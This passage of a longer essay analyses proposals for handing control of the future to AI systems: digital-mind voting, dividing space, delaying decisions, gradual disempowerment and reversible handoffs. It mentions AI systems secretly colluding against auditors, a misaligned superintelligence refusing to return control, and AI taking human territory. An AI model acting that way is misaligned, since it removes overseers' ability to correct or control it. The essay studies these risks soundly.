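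Adelstein's most important reply is that keeping humans in charge could exclude far more beings than a handoff would. If digital minds matter morally, they may vastly outnumber humans, and a human government could deny them both a vote and decent treatment. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, though he warns against taking the figure literally. He calculates that a handoff could greatly benefit at least billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised. He argues that taking away one person's vote would be justified if it prevented a war that would wipe out a continent.

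This shows that concern for legitimacy doesn't automatically favour human control. A human government that created billions of conscious workers and gave them no voice would have a poor claim to represent those it governed. But two parts of the argument are weaker. Adelstein's figures concern beings who don't exist yet, and a society could avoid excluding them by not creating them until it had decided what rights they should have. Protecting a group's welfare also doesn't always require giving it votes. Children, his own example, have extensive legal protection without the vote.

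But protection without votes is less secure, because politicians have less to lose by neglecting people who can't vote against them. If digital minds came to understand politics as well as human adults do, it would be hard to justify treating them like children forever.

Adelstein's comparison with a war also depends on certainty about the result. In his example, we know that taking away the vote would save the continent. In a real transfer of control, the people who want power would usually be the ones estimating how much good they would do with it. So even someone who thinks a large enough benefit could justify breaking legitimate procedures has a practical reason to respect them.

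### Votes for minds that can be copied

Adelstein suggests that giving digital minds economic and political rights would be one of the more promising ways to hand over control. They could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. He considers this approach fully consistent with the liberal tradition, which extends rights to beings whose welfare matters.

Goldstein and Salib's warning about easily copied voters applies here, because somebody decides how many digital minds there are and what they are like. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters, and it costs $5 to run a copy of an AI system on election day. A company could outvote all of them for just over $500 million by running enough copies of a system that shared its views. If a rival did the same, the election would go to whichever company could afford more copies. Giving each copy an equal vote would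 therefore give power to whoever made the copies, even if every copy was conscious and voted sincerely.

Human parents also create future voters, but it takes them about 18 years, and their children often disagree with them. These limits have protected democracy without anyone writing them into law. A democracy with digital citizens would need rules to replace them, and each possible rule has drawbacks.

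- Copies of the same mind could share a single vote. A company might then make slightly different versions, so officials would have to decide how different two minds must be to count as separate citizens.
- New minds could wait for years before voting, and live independently of their makers during that time. This would make a sudden flood of votes impossible, but a patient company could still plan ahead.
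- Digital minds could elect a fixed share of the legislature, however many of them there were. Copying would no longer increase their total power, though it could still decide which of them controlled that share. Someone would also have to choose the share, and any fixed number might come to look unjust as the digital population grew.

A combination of these rules might work well enough. But the rules would largely determine who held power, so giving digital minds the vote can't by itself make a handoff legitimate. If the company that built most of the systems also wrote the rules, the result could be close to a coup.

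### Humans nearby, AI systems far away

Adelstein's proposed compromise would avoid some of these disputes by dividing space instead of votes. Humans would have unrestricted control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while morally reflective AI systems would direct the rest of the universe. This closely resembles the trade between Nora and Omar. Most people care mainly about what happens near the Earth, and impatient people have even less reason to care about distant galaxies because they will take so long to reach. A totalist would give up almost nothing by leaving humanity one star out of roughly 10²².

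As a division of resources, this proposal is one of the most attractive in the debate. It would do well on many easygoing views because humans could build the society they wanted, and on fussy views because someone would look for the best use of the remaining resources. Humans would also keep a real say over their own lives, which partly answers the objection about disenfranchisement.

But the two sides care more about what happens in each other's territory than Nora and Omar do. Adelstein accepts that people would object if the AI systems built giant torture chambers in distant space, and that many might be horrified by an enormous population of lives barely worth living. Reports from a galaxy millions of light years away would take millions of years to arrive, so humans couldn't rely on inspections. Any limits would have to be part of the settlers' goals before they left.

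The AI systems might in turn object to what humans did in the solar system, since unrestricted control there would include the freedom to run vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Adelstein recognises that serious moral mistakes could continue there, but thinks this is worth accepting in exchange for good values everywhere else. Adding a ban on torture in both territories would be sensible, but human control would then no longer be unrestricted.

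He also doesn't explain which humans would control the solar system. A dictator could accept the same deal, and the other eight billion people might gain nothing from it. The proposal therefore still needs a fair system of government among humans.

Enforcement is the most serious problem. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with access to resources in space might capture a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could then dominate everyone else without military action. AI systems that directed billions of galaxies would have a far greater advantage over a single solar system. Humans could hold their territory only if star systems were very easy to defend, or if the AI systems chose to keep their promise.

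A promise might not be enough, because Adelstein wants these systems to revise their values when they meet better arguments. They might sincerely conclude that the solar system should serve some better purpose, or that they had a duty to rescue the digital minds suffering there. To rule this out, their makers would have to give them at least one commitment that no argument could change. That would be a small and probably desirable form of lock-in, but it conflicts with handing control to systems whose values remain open to revision.

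Several independent groups of AI systems could guarantee the agreement, each promising to resist any group that broke it. Humans would still need to know that the groups weren't secretly cooperating. A reader commenting at Forethought asked which bodies could audit changes in AI systems' values, or agreement between different models. Nobody has built an institution that could do this for superintelligent systems. Human auditors would probably need help from AI systems, which they would then have to trust.

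Dividing space would therefore give humans little protection against misaligned AI, which could take the solar system as well. It would mainly protect them if trustworthy AI systems reached moral conclusions that most humans didn't share. Humans would need nearly as much evidence of alignment before agreeing to the division as they would before a complete handoff.

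## Postponing the permanent decision

Nobody yet has enough evidence that AI systems are aligned to justify either handing control to them completely or dividing space with them. The obvious response is to wait for that evidence, though a rival could seize control in the meantime, and the people who waited might ignore what they had learned.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a controller must choose between two permanent futures, given two equally likely moral views. Each future is worth 1 on one view and 0.2 on the other, so choosing now has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

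If the controller studies the question first, suppose it has an 80% chance of choosing correctly. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84, so the option value is 0.24. Christiano's case for building an aligned AI first relied on the same reasoning, but it assumed that people could wait safely. Suppose instead there is a probability d that the controller loses control while it waits, and that the future is then worth only 0.1. The value of waiting becomes

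(1 − d) × 0.84 + d × 0.1 = 0.84 − 0.74d

This is more than 0.6 if d is below 0.24 ÷ 0.74, or about 32%.

The controller might also learn the answer and fail to act on it. If it acts on what it learns only half the time, and otherwise chooses as it would have at the start, safe waiting is worth 0.72 and the limit on d falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.62, or about 19%.

| Change to the original example | Waiting pays if d is below |
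|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| The controller acts on what it learns half the time | 19% |
| Study gives only a 60% chance of choosing correctly | 14% |
| Losing control leads to a future worth −1 | 13% |

A limit on total risk also limits how long the decision can be postponed. At a constant risk of 1% a year, d reaches 32% after about 39 years, and at 0.1% a year it takes about 390 years. Keeping d below 32% for 10,000 years would require a yearly risk below about 1 in 25,000.

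Waiting as long as these limits allow would usually be a mistake, because the controller should stop waiting once the expected benefit of another year of learning falls below the expected loss from another year of risk. If study halves the remaining chance of a wrong choice every 50 years, the best time to decide is after about 4 years at a yearly risk of 1%, 140 years at 0.1%, and 300 years at 0.01%. Very long delays make sense only if the world is extremely safe and moral learning is slow but continues.

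Economists have studied similar choices since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, analysed irreversible decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for waiting to have this value: the benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and delay brings new information. In its example, a forest may or may not contain something valuable. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it after a wait is worth 140 either way. At even odds, a promise to keep the forest for ever would be worth 190 on average, and waiting to find out before deciding would be worth 230.

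The OECD also warns that delay gains nothing if no further information could resolve the uncertainty. Some moral disagreements may be like this, especially if anti-realism is true. In that case people could still use the time to negotiate, but they shouldn't expect to learn which side is right through more study.

### Who would use the option

People who fear that the future may be bad sometimes argue that we should still prevent extinction, because later generations could decide to end civilisation. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that the inhabitants of a terrible future would be very unlikely to have both the power and the will to do so. If they had both, the future would probably not have become so terrible.

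The same problem affects the choice of a controller. The calculation above assumed that a controller that ignored new knowledge would choose no worse than it would have at the start. But if half of the possible later controllers would choose futures worth 0.84 and the other half had become callous enough to choose futures worth 0.3, waiting would be worth 0.57, and choosing now would be better even with no risk of a takeover.

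One reader commented that option value is most convincing when the options are your own. This reader didn't trust humanity to make the same choices they would, and feared that even reflective people might endorse severe punishment or accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits. Another reader objected to the title, since the argument shows only that preventing extinction doesn't reliably preserve good options. This distinction matters because delay is much more valuable if people also use the time to make cruel or careless controllers less likely.

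### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for delay is the long reflection, which both Ord and MacAskill have promoted. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three phases for humanity: make existential risk low and keep it low, reflect on what we truly want, and then achieve our potential. He suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more, while MacAskill has spoken of tens of thousands of years and even a million. MacAskill argues that a civilisation that could last billions of years spending tens of thousands on reflection would be like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career.

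Only some kinds of change would have to stop. Ord wants humanity to be confident about the broad shape of its aims before taking any bold step that could determine much of its future, such as redesigning human biology. MacAskill would delay settling other star systems. Science and argument could continue, and AI systems could supply new ideas and perhaps new moral experiences. Humans would make the moral judgements at first, though they might gradually hand more of them over to AI systems. MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism, but has said that it would be quite reckless simply to tell AI systems to work out what is right and do it.

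Somebody would have to enforce the delay. Ord guesses that the world needs a bare minimum of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He worries that a single world state could become totalitarian or lock in bad values.

MacAskill hopes that the reflection will lead people to converge on a goal, but he also considers a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursue different values. Ord's standard could apply to each irreversible step separately, so people might permit one project while still debating another. In either case, someone would have to judge when people were confident enough, and anyone who disliked the likely conclusion would have a reason to ask for more time.

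MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one possible form of viatopia, his term for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction. He suggests that such a society would need wealth, scientific knowledge and ways to avoid war, and that better arguments should tend to win its debates. It would also need enough stability that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

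More time might not produce better judgement, even if a society waited 10,000 years. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the long reflection treats a shortage of thinking time as humanity's main problem, when humans may not be safe builders or overseers of powerful AI. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

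### Hanson's objection

In the blog post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson argues that the delay would require far more control than its supporters admit. Many small, individually harmless choices can add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. The spread of cars would be an example, since whole cities now depend on them. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

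That government might never give up its power. People would get used to a static world of moral discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, such as 90% support, just over a tenth of the population could prolong the delay for ever.

Hanson builds on Stocker's essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. Stocker doubts that people can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and he expects that only authoritarian institutions could make so many individuals and groups give up short-term gains. He also asks why humanity would want to stop if it did manage to spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project.

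In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of the post, one participant accepted that an endless reflection would be worrying, but thought it better than extinction caused by AI or a future in which economic competition had changed people's values beyond recognition. The participant also noted that most of human history was extremely static by modern standards, so people may be well suited to a society that changes little.

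Another participant thought the dispute stemmed from different values, because Hanson doesn't especially want the future to be good by present standards. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a society of emulated human brains that many readers find bleak. Someone, apparently Hanson himself, replied that this society would contain a great deal he values, probably more than today's world. He said he would prefer it, even without any constraints, to an eternal long reflection.

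A later comment in the discussion pointed out another weakness in the comparison with AI disasters. The long reflection would take centuries, but people expect to learn whether AGI is dangerous within a century or two. Ord's plan also makes the world safe before the reflection begins. The long reflection is therefore not a way to survive the arrival of AGI, and if the reflection comes too late, its conclusions may not matter.

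Hanson's objection is strong against an attempt to stop every change that would be hard to reverse, but much weaker against a few specific restrictions, such as a ban on leaving the solar system. He accepts that the world might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and Ord's proposal for minimal international rules is closer to that than to the total control Hanson describes. However, a few restrictions would still leave people's values open to many other pressures.

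### Competition while people wait

Values can come to dominate because the people who hold them multiply faster, even if nobody else finds the arguments for them convincing. Suppose that 1% of people hold values that make their group grow 0.1% a year faster than everyone else, perhaps because they want more descendants or more copies of themselves. After 10,000 years, more than 99% of people would belong to that group. A reader of Hanson's post similarly warned that the ideas that spread most easily might come to dominate a long reflection.

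Competition could also take power away from humans as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a revolt by AI systems or a sudden jump in their abilities. People influence large social systems partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly just because the systems need human work and thought. If AI systems replaced that work, both kinds of influence would weaken.

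The economy shows most clearly how this might work. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up roughly 70% of GDP. Coffee is easy to buy because many people want it and earn the money to buy it by working. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on close human supervision might lose customers to faster competitors. Even before machines could do a job, people would have less reason to train for it.

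People might become richer while this was happening. If an economy grew a thousandfold and humanity's share fell from 100% to 1%, people would have ten times as much as before but almost no control over the rest of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, AI businesses could outbid people for land and energy until many people could no longer afford necessities.

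Changes in the economy would also affect states and culture. A government that raises most of its money by taxing workers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and it would lose much of that reason if it taxed AI profits instead. AI systems could also replace human artists, advisers and companions, and so produce more of the culture that forms people's opinions. Companies that profited from automation could use their wealth to influence politicians and the public, and so win rules that made them richer still.

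According to Kulveit and colleagues, "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this, and aligning each AI system with its developers' intentions would not be enough. They identify a real weakness in plans that rely on waiting, because people might keep their formal right to decide but lose the power to enforce a decision. Their claim that the loss would be permanent is less certain. Voters could tax AI companies or give every citizen shares in them while they still had the leverage, and loyal AI advisers could warn people about the danger. A society that plans to postpone the choice of controller would still need to adopt these remedies early.

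### Whether AI could narrow people's opinions

Even people who kept their power might learn little from waiting if they all relied on the same advisers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between people and language models. A model learns opinions from human writing and repeats them to its users, whose later writing helps train the next model.

In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person regularly makes an imperfect measurement and tells the AI their current estimate. The AI combines the estimates and reports the result to everyone. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI, so they count their own opinions twice. Their next estimates carry the error back to the AI, and their confidence grows much faster than their evidence.

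The outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person, λ₁, and how much each person trusts the AI, λ₂. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate full weight, and 0 means ignoring it. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, the group eventually finds the truth. If it is greater, the group is certain to settle on a false answer. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 on both sides is enough to cause this.

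This clearly explains how a group could become confident for bad reasons, but it depends on nobody ever noticing the double counting. It also becomes implausible for large groups if trust doesn't fall as the group grows. With 100 million users, trust of just over one part in 10,000 on each side would guarantee a false consensus. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, and that fact-checking works against a false consensus.

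They then ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents played people with opinions on four controversial topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted a supposed expert, another copy of the same language model, which based its answers on the agents' own views. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the agents' average opinion rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the agents received no outside evidence and all ran on the same model, the result may reflect that model's behavior more than people's.

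The last part of the study uses 837,989 real conversations from 167,062 users, recorded over a year by a website offering access to ChatGPT. The researchers extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely the concepts were spread across it. The main analysis covered concepts connected with morality, politics or religion.

| Test | Result on the main measure of diversity |
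|---|---|
| Trend over the year among GPT-4 users | Fell |
| Trend over the year among GPT-3.5 users | Rose |
| Change in trend at three model updates | Turned downwards each time |
| Effect of updates on individual heavy users | Downwards, but not statistically significant |

The researchers repeated the test on heavy users with six combinations of measures and data. All six results pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped after updates. For instance, people may have used the new versions for different tasks. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention, not what they believe about them, so two users could argue opposite sides of a dispute about religious freedom and mention the same concepts.

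The study is therefore a reason to monitor the problem, but not much evidence that AI is already locking in values. If the effect is real, waiting becomes less useful. In the example at the start, cutting the chance of a correct choice from 80% to 60% lowered the acceptable risk of losing control from 32% to 14%. To learn from a long delay, a society would need AI advisers that reason in different ways, and some people who form their views without consulting them.

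### Temporary commitments and slower progress

Governments could keep some options open without starting a long reflection. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson had a similar idea, and argued to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. The limit could also depend on how much computing has taken place. If AI systems think a thousand times faster than people, a law that expires after 20 calendar years would last for 20,000 years of their experience.

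The members of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, postponed a permanent decision by starting with interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks temporary rules would especially suit the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space, where nobody yet knows enough to make a permanent decision.

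Expiry dates would partly answer Hanson's worry about a delay that nobody could end, but they would make a very long delay hard to sustain. A restriction that needed renewal every 20 years would have to pass 500 votes in 10,000 years. Even with a 99.5% chance of passing each vote, it would have only about an 8% chance of surviving them all. Expiry dates would also do little against a ruler who used each period in power to secure the next, since that ruler could control the renewal vote.

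Rules for space could delay expansion beyond the Earth, one of the most important irreversible steps. Countries could ban large-scale mining in space, or require international approval before anyone claimed resources there. The rules might take effect only if the space economy reached 1% the size of the Earth's. A new treaty could allow travel beyond the solar system only for scientific purposes, or only with international agreement. Such a clause might be easy to add now because governments seem to think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades, but this also makes it hard to get them to discuss the subject seriously.

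Forethought also considers how to slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress accelerates sharply. The leading countries might agree to build only a certain number of chips or power stations each year, but each might fear that its rival would cheat. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful, because leaders already in power would have little desire to risk a new world order, and spying would make cheating hard to hide. Cooperation could last if each country could respond to what the other did.

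Another approach would give one country or alliance a large enough lead that it could slow down without being overtaken. To get rivals to accept this, it could promise to share the benefits and respect their independence. MacAskill argues that 80% of a very large prize is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. Most national leaders would probably agree, although someone who valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two. The danger is that the leading country or alliance might break its promise and rule alone. MacAskill therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a project that includes every country, or a leading country that divides power internally.

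Whether slower progress reduces the risk of losing control depends on where the risk comes from. If each new generation of AI is dangerous because developers have too little time to test it, going more slowly should help. But if an unstable period carries a 2% risk of a coup each year, the total risk is about 4% if the period lasts two years and 18% if it lasts ten. Governments would therefore need to secure power against coups as well as slow the technology.

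### A handoff that people could reverse

The Forethought podcast with Adelstein discussed whether people should be able to take back control after a handoff or should "tie ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, whose crew tied him to his ship's mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A reversible handoff has option value, but people might reverse one that was going well.

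Suppose that a handoff has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 0.9 and otherwise leads to one worth 0, while taking back control leads to a future worth 0.3. An irreversible handoff has an expected value of 0.63. If people would reverse 80% of the failures, the power to do so adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.07. But each mistaken reversal of a success loses 0.6, so the power is worth having only if people would reverse fewer than about 17% of the successes. If failures were worth −1 instead of 0, the power would be worth having even if people reversed almost three quarters of the successes.

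The case for a binding handoff to AI systems is strongest when failures would be mild and people would probably reject good moral conclusions because they sounded strange. It could also help rivals who feared that one of them would later take control of the systems. Whoever can reverse a handoff still holds the final power, so a small group could stage a coup by capturing the means of reversal. A committee drawn from many countries would be harder to capture, but it might react too slowly in an emergency.

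A legal right to reverse a handoff to AI systems would help only if the systems accepted correction, or during an early period when people could still shut them down. A misaligned superintelligence could refuse to give back control. A sensible compromise would be to hand over a limited set of decisions for a fixed term, keep enough human expertise to take them back, and require a new decision before each extension. People would also need to practise taking back control, since they would not otherwise know whether they still could.

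Developers make a smaller choice of this kind when they decide what values to give their models. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill again warned against locking in today's best guesses. Anthropic's document on Claude's character leaves some room for correction, since even its fallback ideals can be refined. But the choice of ideals, and of whose refinements count, could still have lasting effects.
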